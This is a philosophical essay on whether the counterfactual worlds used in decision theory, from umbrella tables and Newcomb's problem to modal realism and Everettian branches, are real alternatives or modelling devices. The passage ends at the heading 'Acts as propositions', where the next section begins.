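# Are the counterfactual worlds of decision theory real alternatives or modelling devices?

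## What does a decision theory use other worlds for?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. In nearly every version, the theorist lists the things the agent could do, works out how well each would turn out, and recommends the best. The agent will do only one of them, so most of the list concerns things that never happen. Philosophers often describe the list in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and ours is one of them.

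Philosophers disagree about whether other possible worlds exist as anything more than descriptions. David Lewis held that they exist in the same sense as ours does, a view called modal realism, but one can fill in a decision table without believing this. Some people go further and deny that there is any fact about what would have happened if the agent had chosen otherwise. Whether they can still give coherent advice depends on where the other worlds enter the calculation, and they enter at more than one place.

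### An everyday choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains Leonard Savage's theory with the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a walk. Savage's 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* is the best-known account of choice under uncertainty. In the example's table, the rows are acts and the columns are states, meaning features of the world that the walker does not control. Each cell holds the outcome that an act and a state together produce.

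| | It stays dry | It rains |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella at home | a pleasant walk with both hands free | a soaking |
| Carry the umbrella | a pleasant walk with one hand full | a pleasant walk with one hand full |

To get advice out of the table one needs two sorts of number. A credence is the agent's degree of belief in a state, expressed as a probability. A utility measures how much the agent wants an outcome. Suppose the walker has credence 0.3 in rain, and puts the walk with both hands free at 10, the walk with one hand full at 8 and the soaking at 0. The expected utility of an act is the sum of its utilities, each multiplied by the credence in its state:

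- without umbrella: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7
- with umbrella: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 8 = 8

So the walker should carry the umbrella unless their credence in rain drops below 0.2. The reference article *Decision Theory* treats expected utility as a way of assessing choices. On that account, a rational person doesn't have to calculate expected utility and need only act as if they maximised it. This leaves some room for the view that the columns are the theorist's modelling device.

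### Two kinds of "if"

Taking an umbrella has no influence on the weather, so a single credence in rain serves for both rows. In many other choices, the act does influence the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he had better not study, because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it. His mistake is to treat passing as independent of studying, when studying makes passing more likely. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* draws the general lesson that the states in a decision table must be independent of the acts.

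Another repair is to let the probability of a state vary with the act, and probability theory has a tool ready for that. The conditional probability of B given A is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

and the ratio has no value when P(A) is zero. Say the student's credences are 0.4 that he studies and passes, 0.1 that he studies and fails, 0.2 that he passes without studying and 0.3 that he fails without studying. Then his probability of passing given that he studies is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8, and given that he does not study it is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. Everything in the calculation comes from his present opinions about the one world he lives in.

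It is tempting to read the 0.8 as the probability that he *would* pass if he *were* to study. English has two kinds of conditional, though, and they can part company. The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Ernest Adams, and von Fintel (2012), in *Subjunctive conditionals*, words it like this:

- "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, somebody else did."
- "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have."

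Anyone who knows that somebody killed President Kennedy will accept the "did" sentence. The "would have" sentence is a much stronger claim, because it requires something like a second gunman waiting in case the first one failed.

Conditional probability goes with the "did" sentence. If we give credence 0.95 to Oswald as the killer, 0.05 to somebody else, and zero to Kennedy's having survived, then the probability that somebody else did it, given that Oswald did not, is 0.05 / 0.05, which is 1. The "would have" sentence is about what would have happened if Oswald had never fired, and in most such cases Kennedy presumably survives. But the cases in which he survives have credence zero, and conditioning cannot raise it. A counterfactual is a claim of this second sort, about what would be the case if something were true that is false or may be false.

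### Three uses that one phrase covers

"Other worlds" therefore does at least three jobs in decision theory.

Open possibilities are the ways things may be for all the agent knows. The walker has not looked outside, so rain and no rain are both open. One of them is already actual, and we speak of two worlds because the walker does not know which.

Alternative acts are the worlds in which the agent does something other than what it actually does. If the walker is going to take the umbrella, the stroll without it is one of these worlds, and no forecast, however good, will make it actual.

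Ruled-out worlds are those that the agent's evidence has excluded. For example, the walker sees rain through the window and asks what would have been best if it had been dry. The world where Kennedy survived is also ruled out.

The boundaries depend on what the agent knows. Until the walker has decided, leaving the umbrella at home is both an open possibility and an alternative act. Once the walker is certain of taking it, leaving it at home is still an alternative act, but the worlds where that happens are ruled out. Some of the trouble in this subject comes from taking arguments that are sound for the undecided walker and applying them to the decided one.

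Existing theories treat the three differently. Savage's acts include every way of assigning outcomes to states, so strictly, the umbrella table should have a row for an act that gets you soaked in both rain and sunshine, which nobody could perform. The forum post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objects to this. One of its two requirements on a decision theory is "austerity", which means that an agent should not have to rank things it considers impossible, such as an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it does not. The post prefers the framework of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which beliefs and desires both attach to propositions, such as "it rains" and "I will pick up the pen". Every proposition except the contradiction has a probability above zero, so the agent considers its alternative acts as open possibilities, and the ruled-out worlds do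 not appear.

Believing that there are no other worlds does not commit a person to a particular decision theory. Someone with this belief could regard open possibilities as ignorance, treat alternative acts as a device for calculating, and give no weight to worlds that the evidence has ruled out. Another person with the same belief could give those worlds considerable weight because they want to stick to plans they made before the evidence came in.

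### Newcomb's problem

None of this affects the advice about umbrellas, but it does affect the advice in a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb, which Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already guessed the agent's choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all of this.

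| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

As far as the agent knows, Nozick's predictor has never been wrong about the agent's choices. Suppose the agent's credence that the prediction is right is 0.99 given either act, and that utility equals dollars.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an act by the outcomes that are probable given the news that the agent does it. Its formula weights each outcome by a conditional probability:

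V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

EDT recommends taking one box by a wide margin, and it would do so even if the predictor were much less accurate. The two expected payoffs are equal at an accuracy of 50.05%, and EDT recommends one box at any accuracy above that.

Causal decision theory (CDT) values an act by what it would bring about, holding fixed whatever the agent cannot affect. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that a person weighing a major decision should ask, of each act, what would happen if they performed it. The formula they took up, which Robert Stalnaker had proposed in a letter to Lewis, replaces the conditional probability with the probability of a counterfactual:

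U(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × u(A and S)

Here "A □→ S" abbreviates "if the agent were to do A, then S would obtain". The predictor has already acted and nothing the agent does now can change the contents of the box. So the probability that the box would be full if the agent took one is just the probability that it is full, and likewise if the agent took both. With credence 0.5 that it is full:

- one box: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000
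- both boxes: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

CDT recommends taking both boxes. Any credence other than 0.5 would give the same recommendation, because the two sums would still differ by $1,000.

It would be easy to think that the two theories disagree because they start from different opinions about the boxes. They need not. Suppose the agent is undecided, with credence 0.5 in each act. A 99% accurate predictor then gives this single table of credences, from which both calculations follow:

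| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 0.005 | 0.495 |

EDT stays within a row and scales it up until it adds to 1. CDT adds up the columns, gets 0.5 and 0.5, and applies those totals to each row. To value taking both boxes, CDT thus puts a weight of 0.5 on taking both and finding a million, a combination in which the agent has a credence of 0.005. The additional weight comes from worlds where the agent takes one box and finds it full. CDT moves it across to worlds that match those in everything except the act and what follows from it. (One general method for moving weight like this is imaging.)

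### Where the other worlds are in the formulas

EDT's formula contains no counterfactual. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* treats a proposition as a region in the space of all possible worlds, and the value of an act as the weighted average of the values of the parts of its region. Every world that carries weight in the region "I take one box" is one that the undecided agent might, for all it knows, be living in. The calculation never moves from one of these worlds to a nearby one. But EDT still compares the regions of two acts, and the actual world lies in only one of them. EDT therefore still needs alternative acts, although it can treat them as open possibilities as long as the agent hasn't ruled them out.

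Stalnaker's version of CDT uses other worlds to interpret counterfactuals. "A □→ S" is true when S holds in the nearest world where A holds. An agent who takes one box, and whose credence in "if I were to take both, the box would be full" is 0.5, therefore has an opinion about a world that is not actual. In *Causal decision theories*, a page on the Alignment Forum, the agent constructs that world by taking the universe as it will be at the moment of acting, changing only the physical act, and running the laws of physics forward from there.

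Lewis's own version looks more innocent. He has

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(K and A)

where each K is a dependency hypothesis, a maximally specific claim about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. For Newcomb's problem two of them are enough: the box is full whichever act the agent chooses, or it is empty whichever act the agent chooses. There is no arrow in the formula. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, argues that the arrows have only gone inside the K's, because Lewis took each hypothesis to be a conjunction of counterfactuals, one for each act, saying what the chances would then be. Brian Skyrms wanted to keep unanalysed counterfactuals out and let his hypotheses describe only the causally relevant factors beyond the agent's influence. Even he, as Gallow shows by quotation, was content to have his theory restated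 in counterfactuals, provided that he could define them himself.

That proviso matters because CDT's advice depends on which counterfactuals one uses. *Two-boxing is irrational* points out that English speakers often use counterfactuals that reason from a later event back to an earlier one. If someone is obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep, it is natural to say that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. On this reading, "if I were to take only the opaque box, it would be full" is very probable, since the predictor would have foreseen the choice, and the causal formula then favours taking one box. The paper does not press the point, and allows that Gibbard and Harper can simply stipulate a conditional that behaves as they need. That seems right, but it means that causal theorists cannot just take their counterfactuals from ordinary usage, so someone has to explain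 why choices should be based on the stipulated ones.

The same freedom exists when the alternatives are settings of variables in a diagram. The forum post *Decision theory* uses the causal networks of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which one sets a variable from outside, ignoring its usual causes, and recalculates everything downstream. The post describes three variables that one might set in Newcomb's problem. An agent that sets its own action leaves the prediction unchanged and takes both boxes. If it instead sets its inner workings, which the predictor has inspected, the contents of the opaque box change too, and it takes only that box. It also takes one box if it sets the output of the abstract computation that it and the predictor's model of it both carry out. All three calculations are well defined, but Pearl's method gives what would happen once someone has chosen which variable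 to set, and the recommendation depends on that choice.

### Four tests of coherence

Someone who denies that these worlds are real alternatives but still wants to give advice needs a coherent theory. "Coherent" can mean several things here, and a theory may be coherent in one sense but not in another.

At a minimum, it means that the theory is consistent in its verdicts as well as its claims. The simple umbrella formula, which uses one credence per column for both rows, can fail this requirement. In Newcomb's problem, with the columns labelled "full" and "empty" and a credence of 0.5, it gave $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for two. If we label the columns "prediction right" and "prediction wrong" instead, the credence in a right prediction is 0.99, so one box is worth $990,000 and two are worth $11,000. The advice reverses, though the agent and its opinions are the same. Lewis noticed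 that this formula depends on how one divides up the states, and he allowed only dependency hypotheses as columns. EDT's formula and Stalnaker's are each unaffected by the relabelling. The problem is rather pressing for someone who regards the columns as devices, because they cannot say that the right columns are the ones that match the real alternatives and need another rule for choosing columns.

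The theory should also assign a sensible value to every option it compares. In Gallow's example, a bet on a coin toss costs $100 and pays $1 on heads, so taking it loses either $99 or $100. Suppose there is no fact about how the coin would land if one took the bet. Then "if I took the bet I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet I would lose $100" are both false, and each gets probability zero. Stalnaker's formula multiplies both losses by zero and values the bet at zero, the same as declining it. So a theorist cannot deny that there are such counterfactual facts and keep that formula unchanged. Lewis's version avoids this problem because it relies only on what the *chances* would be. EDT assigns no value to an act A when the agent is certain that it will not do A, because the ratio P(S and A) / P(A) is then undefined.

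This test does not require an agent to have an opinion about everything. According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in asking only that preferences be "coherently extendible", meaning that one could fill any gaps without breaking a rule of rationality. A theory that purports to rank two options but has no number for one of them is in a worse position than an agent with such gaps.

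The theory also should not recommend a series of choices that leads to a sure loss, or a plan that it will later recommend abandoning. The textbook example of a sure loss is the money pump, which the same edition describes. An agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C. It starts with A, trades it for B, trades B for C, and then gives up C plus some money to get A back. Each trade fits its preferences, but it ends up with A and less money than it started with.

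Abandoned plans are more contentious. Before the predictor has made its guess, an agent's disposition can affect what goes into the box, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants on CDT's behalf that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box. Once the boxes are in place, CDT recommends taking both, so it seems to endorse a plan and then abandon it. The encyclopedia replies that an agent directly controls only its present act, never a whole sequence of acts, so a sequence is rational if each choice in it is. If that is right, abandoning the plan is no fault. The test is still worth applying, but a causal theorist can accept failing this half of it, while hardly anyone would accept a sure loss.

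Finally, a theory should be able to state its verdicts without the worlds that it denies. EDT can do this while the agent is undecided. Its verdict is that the agent should take one box, because the agent's credence that the box is full, given that it takes only that box, is 0.99. For CDT, the requirement is hardest to meet when the predictor is infallible. An agent certain that the predictor is infallible takes one box and gets $1,000,000. The causal theorist maintains that it would have done better to take both, but the agent has zero credence in the world where it does so and gets $1,001,000. Someone who denies that there is any such world has to put the point differently. They might say that the opaque box held a million whatever the agent did, and that the transparent box held another thousand, which the agent did not take. All of that describes the actual room except "whatever the agent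 did", which covers an act that the agent did not do.

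## What would it mean for a counterfactual world to be real, and would it change a decision?

The causal theorist holds that an agent who took one box would have got $1,001,000 by taking both. Whether there is anywhere that the agent does so depends on what a possible world is. Suppose the walker in the umbrella example took the umbrella and it then rained. The walker could have left it at home and come back soaked, and philosophers describe the world where that happens in at least five ways.

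### Five accounts of the soaked walker

For David Lewis, the world where the walker gets wet is another universe, as concrete as this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* gives his central thesis that a proposition is possible if and only if it is true at one of these concrete worlds. Everything in a world is related in space and time to everything else in it, but things in different worlds have no such relation and do not affect each other. "Actual" works like "here" and refers to the speaker's own world, so the wet person is right to call their world actual. Strictly, that person is not the walker, because nobody inhabits two worlds, but the walker's counterpart, someone similar enough to represent what the walker could have done.

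Lewis argued for such worlds on the grounds that they are useful, since he had no observations of them to offer. Bricker (2014), in *Lewis's On the Plurality of Worlds*, explains that a philosopher who accepts the worlds can define many notions that would otherwise go unexplained, much as mathematicians who accept sets can interpret all of mathematics in terms of them. Lewis thought this was a reason to believe in the worlds but not a decisive one, since the theory might have hidden drawbacks, or a rival might offer the same benefits without them.

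Robert Stalnaker, whose nearest-world reading of counterfactuals appeared in the causal formula, holds one such rival view. He takes a possible world to be a way things might have been, which is a property the whole universe could have had. The universe has only one of these properties. The others exist in whatever sense properties exist, but there is no wet person anywhere. Lewis (1986) calls such substitutes "ersatz" worlds in "Paradise on the Cheap?", a chapter of *On the Plurality of Worlds*.

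In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke held that we stipulate possible worlds rather than observe them like distant places through a telescope. If someone says "consider a situation in which this walker leaves the umbrella at home", the situation concerns this walker because the speaker said so. This settles who is in the world, but a decision theorist needs more. One can stipulate a situation where the walker leaves the umbrella and gets soaked, and another where the walker leaves it and a neighbour offers a lift, but that doesn't settle which of the two *would* have come about.

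Gideon Rosen's modal fictionalism, from 1990, lets people talk about other possible worlds as Lewis does without believing that those worlds exist. "There is a world where the walker gets soaked" is short for "according to the story that there are many worlds, there is one where the walker gets soaked". Similarly, we can say "a detective lives at 221B Baker Street" because it is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories.

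Stalnaker, Kripke and Rosen can all agree that there is a right answer about what could have happened. On the device view there need not be one, because the worlds are parts of a model used for choosing, and the model only has to be good for that. Hardly anyone defends the view under that name, but some people come close. *Life Possible Worlds* mentions philosophers who never quite speak of possible worlds, only of an "index set" that one may regard as the set of worlds. Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, holds a similar view about probability. He imagines creatures who draw maps with blue lines where they find water and green baskets where they find food. It is no mystery that they follow the blue lines when they are thirsty, because they drew the lines for that purpose. He thinks a probability model is likewise a guide for people who have to decide with imperfect knowledge.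 One could take the same attitude to the columns of a decision table, but it is disputed whether it also suits counterfactuals.

### Four things that a weight could be

Each column in a decision table has a weight, and what that weight means may depend on which worlds exist. In the forum post *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai treats probabilities as weights on complete histories of the world. He lists four interpretations of these weights, all of which he had considered or held at some point, and finds a problem with each.

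| What is real | What a weight measures | Dai's objection |
|---|---|---|
| One possible world | Belief about which world is the real one | Which world gets to be real seems arbitrary. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would have to be very lucky to be alive. We also know nothing about the process that picks the real one. |
| All of them | Belief about which world one is in | Before observing anything, one has no reason to favour any world, yet the weights cannot all be equal. |
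| All of them, to different degrees | How real each world is | Which worlds are more real seems arbitrary, and we know nothing about the process that makes them so. |
| All of them | How much one cares about each world | The weights are still arbitrary, though perhaps values are allowed to be. Or else the reading adds another hard problem to the pile called "values", where it may never be solved. |

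On the second reading, the worlds can't all have equal weight if the list of them is infinite. The weights must add up to 1, but any positive weight repeated forever adds up to more than 1, and zero repeated forever adds up to 0.

Dai thinks the main problem with all four is arbitrariness. An agent's weights before it observes anything should represent total ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains information. For instance, one could suppose that the history of the world is the output of a computer running on random input, which favours histories that a short program can produce. But one must then choose a computer, and a history that needs a long program on one machine may need only a short one on another. Dai considers the reply that evolution has built some information into us, and answers that evolution would itself have to approximate a learner that began in ignorance.

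He leans towards the fourth reading because it tolerates arbitrariness best. It also fits with updateless choice, in which an agent goes on following the policy that looked best before it observed anything, and so keeps caring about worlds that its evidence has since excluded. (The usual test case is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging.)

A commenter on the post raised a version of what seems to me the obvious worry, which is that if there is no fact about which world is real, we might as well care only about the worlds where everything goes well. Dai answered that people don't care only about those worlds, and that they have no more reason to start than to change their utility function so that everything has infinite utility. He also asked whether the commenter would put all their money into lottery tickets if given a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. If not, he suggested,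 perhaps they already care more about simple worlds. The commenter granted that this was a good point, but still felt that there was a question about what they would experience, and said that wishful thinking had failed when they tried it. The question about experience is hard to state on the fourth reading, where the wish comes true in some world and the only thing left to settle is how much one cares about that world.

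### The invariance argument

There is a simple argument that one can choose an umbrella policy without settling whether counterfactual worlds are real. The expected utility formula requires only a set of items with weights and values, and its sums are the same whether or not the items exist. In the umbrella example, the 0.3 for rain might be a credence that the one real world is rainy, a credence that the walker is in a rainy world out of many real worlds, the share of reality that rainy worlds have, or the share of the walker's concern that goes to them. All four give the same totals, 7 without the umbrella and 8 with it. So two people with the same weights and values will make the same choices, even if one is a modal realist and the other thinks the columns are labels.

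The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that the weights and values would be the same. In particular, it assumes that the agent's values do not depend on which of the items exist.

Price gives a reason to doubt that with the slogan "Where goes ontology, there goes possible preference." Decision theory lets an agent care about anything real, so if more things are real, there are more things to care about, including how they compare with one another. He asks whether it is better to leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 each to six of them and $1,000 to the last. No child is worse off under the second will and six are better off, but many people would call it worse because it is unjust.

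Now suppose there is one child, and the seven amounts are what the child would get in seven equally likely states. The first plan is worth $1,000 and the second about $1,086 on average, and nobody could complain that the second is unfair. The two cases have the same numbers and differ only in whether one recipient exists or seven do.

The formula evaluates each column separately and adds up the weighted results. That is easy to defend if only one column is actual, because a good result in one column then never coexists with a bad result in another. If all the columns exist, the agent is choosing a whole distribution of results, and may reasonably care about features of it that no weighted sum captures.

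A defender of the formula can try to describe the outcomes more fully. Wallace (2005), in *Three kinds of branching universe*, an unpublished paper he keeps online but warns he may no longer endorse, discusses someone with one square of chocolate and two friends. This person would choose Alice over Bob if they had to, but would much rather toss a coin. These preferences look inconsistent until the outcomes include how the friend got the chocolate. "Alice gets it by a fair toss" is then better than "Alice gets it by favouritism", and the formula fits the preferences again.

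We can do the same for the seven children by writing "$1,000 while the others get more" in the last child's column. But this entry belongs in the table only if the other children exist, so the repair keeps the formula but loses the invariance. The argument holds for agents who value what happens in each column without regard to the others. Nearly everybody values the outcomes in the umbrella case this way.

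### Does modal realism make acts pointless?

Price did not pursue his principle into the case of Lewis's worlds. Robert Adams had already raised an objection of this sort, which Lewis discusses in a section headed "A Road to Indifference?" Take a swimmer who sees a child drowning and could save it. The objection has three premises:

1. Every possible good and every possible evil exists in some world.
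2. No act changes the total of good and evil across all the worlds.
3. That total is what matters.

It follows that it does not matter whether the swimmer goes in.

The first premise follows from modal realism. A case with only two worlds illustrates the second, which sounds odd because a rescue seems to add something. In one world a swimmer saves a child, and in the other the swimmer's counterpart stays on the beach and the child drowns. If our swimmer goes in, ours is the first world, and if our swimmer stays on the beach, ours is the second. Either way, one child is saved across the two worlds. The swimmer's choice settles which world is ours but doesn't change what the collection contains.

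Lewis therefore rejected the third premise. According to the web essay ePhilosopher, he replied that our desires and our moral concern are mostly egocentric. A decent person wants not to cause evil, which is a desire about oneself that one can act on, whereas wanting other worlds to be different is only an idle wish. The swimmer wants the child in this world to live, and wants not to be someone who let it drown. Both wishes come true if the swimmer goes in, whatever a counterpart does in another world.

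This leaves a problem for anyone whose ethics ranks totals impartially across everything that exists. Lewis was content with that, since he thought such an ethics was no closer to common sense than modal realism is. I think utilitarians can do better. They can hold that we should do the most good we can, and mean the good that our acts *cause*. The rescue causes a child in our world to live, and a drowned counterpart in another world doesn't change that. Indifference follows only if we rank acts by a total that could not have been different.

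Cresswell (2005) argues in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can* that making the worlds abstract would not help. On his account, possible worlds can give the truth conditions of statements of obligation before anyone has said what worlds are, so "the swimmer ought to go in" can be true in a world whether worlds are concrete or abstract. He may be right about the meaning of "ought", but a believer in abstract worlds has a short answer to Adams that Lewis lacks. On that view the first premise is false, because nobody drowns in a way things might have been unless things are that way.

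### Branches that would be real futures

The existence of Lewis's worlds makes little practical difference because we cannot affect them. The Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics describes other worlds that we can affect. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition of two states, such as "spin up" and "spin down". The usual textbook theory includes a rule that the superposition collapses to one of them when someone measures it. The Everett interpretation drops that rule, so after the measurement there is a branch where the instrument shows "up" and a branch where it shows "down", each with an observer who remembers the same past. What the observer does before the measurement affects what happens in both, so Adams's second premise does not hold for branches.

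The theory assigns each branch an amplitude, and the square of the amplitude's size is the branch's weight. In textbook quantum mechanics these squares are the probabilities of the results, a principle called the Born rule. But if every result occurs, it's not clear what they could be probabilities of.

Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, considers Alice, who is about to measure a spin and knows all the physical facts. Greaves rejects Simon Saunders's argument that Alice should expect to become one of her two successors without knowing which. A person can be uncertain only about a fact that they don't know, and Alice knows that one successor will see "up" and the other "down". Greaves argues that there is no further fact about which of them will be the real Alice, just as there may be no fact about an electron's exact location.

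Greaves proposes that the weights measure how much Alice cares about each successor. She follows Derek Parfit, for whom caring about one's own future has always been a matter of caring about later people with the right mental and causal connections to oneself. Alice now has two such people to care about. In Greaves's example, the agent may sign a form before the measurement. If she signs, her spin-up successor will be force-fed olives, which she hates, and her spin-down successor will get chocolate. If she doesn't, nobody eats. Say that olives are worth −1, nothing 0 and chocolate 1, and that the spin-down branch has weight 0.7. Then signing is worth

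0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

and she signs, because she cares more about the successor who gets the chocolate. The sum is the one that an ordinary gambler would do. Greaves puts the parallel this way: many actual successors can do the work that many possible successors do in the usual theory.

The parallel extends to one of the tests of coherence. An agent who bets at odds set by these caring weights, and who responds to the result in any way other than by conditioning on it, can face a set of bets that loses money in *every* branch. That is as bad as a sure loss in the usual sense. (Greaves admits that the argument has no force against an agent who simply ignores the result.)

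Greaves rejects the seemingly fairer rule of caring about every branch equally, because she holds that there is no such thing as the number of branches. How many there are depends on how finely one divides up the quantum state, and physics doesn't single out one division. David Deutsch and David Wallace had gone further and claimed to prove that any rational agent must weight branches by their squared amplitudes, the Born weights. Their proof assumes that a rational agent is indifferent to how the instrument carries out a measurement, provided that the state, the quantity measured and the payoffs are the same. Greaves thinks this begs the question against someone who does care about the branching. She proposes that we accept the squared-amplitude rule without proof, as we accept that people have reason to look after their own future selves.

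### Price's criticism of the caring weights

Price prefers Greaves's approach over the claim that Alice is uncertain, but thinks it gives up the reason for discounting unlikely outcomes. He imagines that a shark has bitten off his right leg. A clinic offers to copy his left leg and attach the copy, with a small risk that he will wake up with no legs. He would accept. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up legless in another ward. He is much less happy about this, and hearing that the other ward is in a branch of very low weight doesn't comfort him.

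In the ordinary case, Price says, we ignore the legless patient beforehand because we are confident that there won't be one. Low credence lets us discount an outcome because it means we are confident the outcome won't exist. In the Everett case, we are certain that it will. Greaves needs a number that justifies discounting the patient, as low credence does, even though we are sure the patient will exist, and Price sees no candidate.

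This gives a direct counterexample to the invariance argument. Suppose someone refuses to make one person miserable to give another a treat. Under ordinary uncertainty they may sign the olive form, since only one future self will exist and the gamble is a good one. If both successors will exist, they have a reason to refuse. In a lottery, the existence of all the successors can instead be a reason to accept the gamble. If a $1 ticket has a one in ten million chance of winning $5 million, the average return is 50 cents, so a person who just wants money should decline. Price suggests that an Everettian might still play, accepting a trivial loss for most successors to make it certain that one of them wins.

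Greaves answered at a conference in 2007 that the successors are all *me*, which makes the case more like ordinary prudence than like dividing goods among other people. Price replies that decision theory doesn't need that distinction, since people on their deathbeds make good decisions about a future they won't see. The theory needs only the self who is choosing, and that self may care about anybody.

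Price made a different complaint in an earlier paper, *Probability in the Everett World*. He describes a character called Heretic, who knows that the two results of measuring a particle have equal weight but chooses as if the weights were 1/3 and 2/3. She gets these weights by applying the Born rule to a different quantum state from the real one, and she is as consistent as anyone else. A believer in the Born rule can say that she is using the wrong state, but Price asks what "wrong" means when both results occur anyway and no branch can show that she weighted them badly.

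I find this convincing against the claim that rationality alone requires the Born weights. It is weaker against Greaves, who had already conceded that an agent could consistently refuse to care about weight. Price also accepts that his own suggestions are not a complete policy for living in such a universe.

### Can one separate the weights from the values?

If existence affects values, it may also affect what we mean by a probability. David Matolcsi argues in a recent forum post, *Probabilities are not the right concept*, that for some questions there is no clean way to define probabilities. He considers defining them with a prior that favours simple hypotheses, but he meets the difficulty Dai raised. Which hypotheses count as simple depends on the choice of computer, and on a strange enough computer, a very short program produces the laws of physics plus Bigfoot in the next room.

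He then tries to define probabilities by bets. Someone's probability for E is p if they are indifferent between getting a prize if E happens and getting the same prize if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below p. This definition fails when E changes the prize's value. For example, a bet that pays dollars if there is hyperinflation is unattractive even to someone who expects hyperinflation. So he tries experiences as prizes instead, and tests them on the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, and a drug makes her forget each waking. Each time she wakes, she chooses between getting a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one if a fresh random number falls below p. He asks at what p she is indifferent.

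- Suppose that two forgotten chocolates are exactly twice as good as one. Betting on heads is worth 1/2. Betting on the random number is worth p/2 from the heads case and 2p/2 from the tails case, or 3p/2 altogether. The two are equal at p = 1/3.
- Suppose that having the same forgotten experience twice is no better than having it once. Betting on heads is still worth 1/2. The random number is now worth p/2 from heads, and from tails half the chance of at least one chocolate, (1 − (1 − p)²)/2. Setting the total equal to 1/2 gives p² − 3p + 1 = 0, so p is about 0.382.

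So her "probability" of heads depends on how much she values a repeated experience. Matolcsi thinks two such experiences are somewhat better than one but not twice as good, which puts his own answer between these figures. The coin is fair throughout. The problem for the definition is that the tails case contains two real wakings, and the bet measures how she values the pair.

Matolcsi still uses probabilities for everyday questions such as whether it will rain, assuming that we live in an ordinary material world outside any simulation. When that assumption is itself in question, he declines to give a number and asks which action leads to a better world by his values. One commenter objected that this criticizes particular theories of probability, not probabilistic reasoning in general. Matolcsi's conclusion lends the objection some support, because he says he still needs a method for weighing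 an action's consequences across infinitely many possible worlds. Those weights would go into the same kind of sum as probabilities do, whether or not one calls them probabilities.

### The branch where the agent chose otherwise

Matolcsi describes his decision to take an umbrella as helping the versions of himself who live in rainy worlds and inconveniencing those who live in dry ones. But once he has decided, the versions he has in mind are all carrying an umbrella. A plurality of this kind covers the columns of the decision table, which are the possible states of the weather, but not the rows, which are the possible acts. The rows matter for the agent who might have taken both boxes, because taking both boxes would have been a different act.

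In the model in Wallace's paper, an agent can bet $1,000 that a particle will decay or that it will not, and the universe then splits into branches.

| | Branch where it decays | Branch where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on decay | $1,000 | nothing |
| Bet against decay | nothing | $1,000 |

Whichever bet the agent makes, both columns come to exist, but only the row for that bet does. Wallace says explicitly that the agent chooses between future states of the *entire* universe, each with its own tree of branches. An agent who bets on decay has one successor with the money and another without it. Neither is a successor the agent would have had by betting the other way, since both bet on decay and neither successor in the other row did. To compare the rows, the agent has to consider a tree that will not exist, so an Everettian needs one of the five accounts of possible worlds as much as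 anyone else does.

Some branches do contain a version of the agent who acts differently. An agent could arrange this by letting a quantum measurement make the choice, but Price notes in a footnote that it happens anyway, because any intention has some small chance of not being carried out. So whatever he decides, some of his successors will do the thing and some will not, and he wonders what is left of the idea of an effective choice. A possible answer is that choosing changes the weights. Suppose that deciding to raise one's hand gives a weight of 0.999 to the branches where it goes up, while deciding not to gives them 0.001. The choice is then effective, but making it means comparing two whole distributions, only one of which will be actual.

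In Newcomb's problem, the stray branches look much like the world the causal theorist describes. An agent decides to take one box, the predictor has foreseen this and put in the million, and in a branch of tiny weight an accident in the agent's brain makes it take both, so it really gets $1,001,000. But the agent cannot choose to have such an accident. If it deliberately takes both boxes, an accurate predictor will usually have foreseen that too, and most of the weight will be on branches where the opaque box is empty. The evidential theorist will say that this comparison is the one that matters and the causal theorist will deny it, so they could agree about every branch and still disagree about how many boxes to take.

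## Can conditional probabilities replace talk of alternative worlds?

In that disagreement, the evidential theorist needs only ordinary conditional probabilities, which someone who believes in a single world can have. If these probabilities are enough for making choices, decision theory can do without alternative worlds, and it no longer matters which account of those worlds is right. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* makes this proposal precise.

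### Acts as propositions

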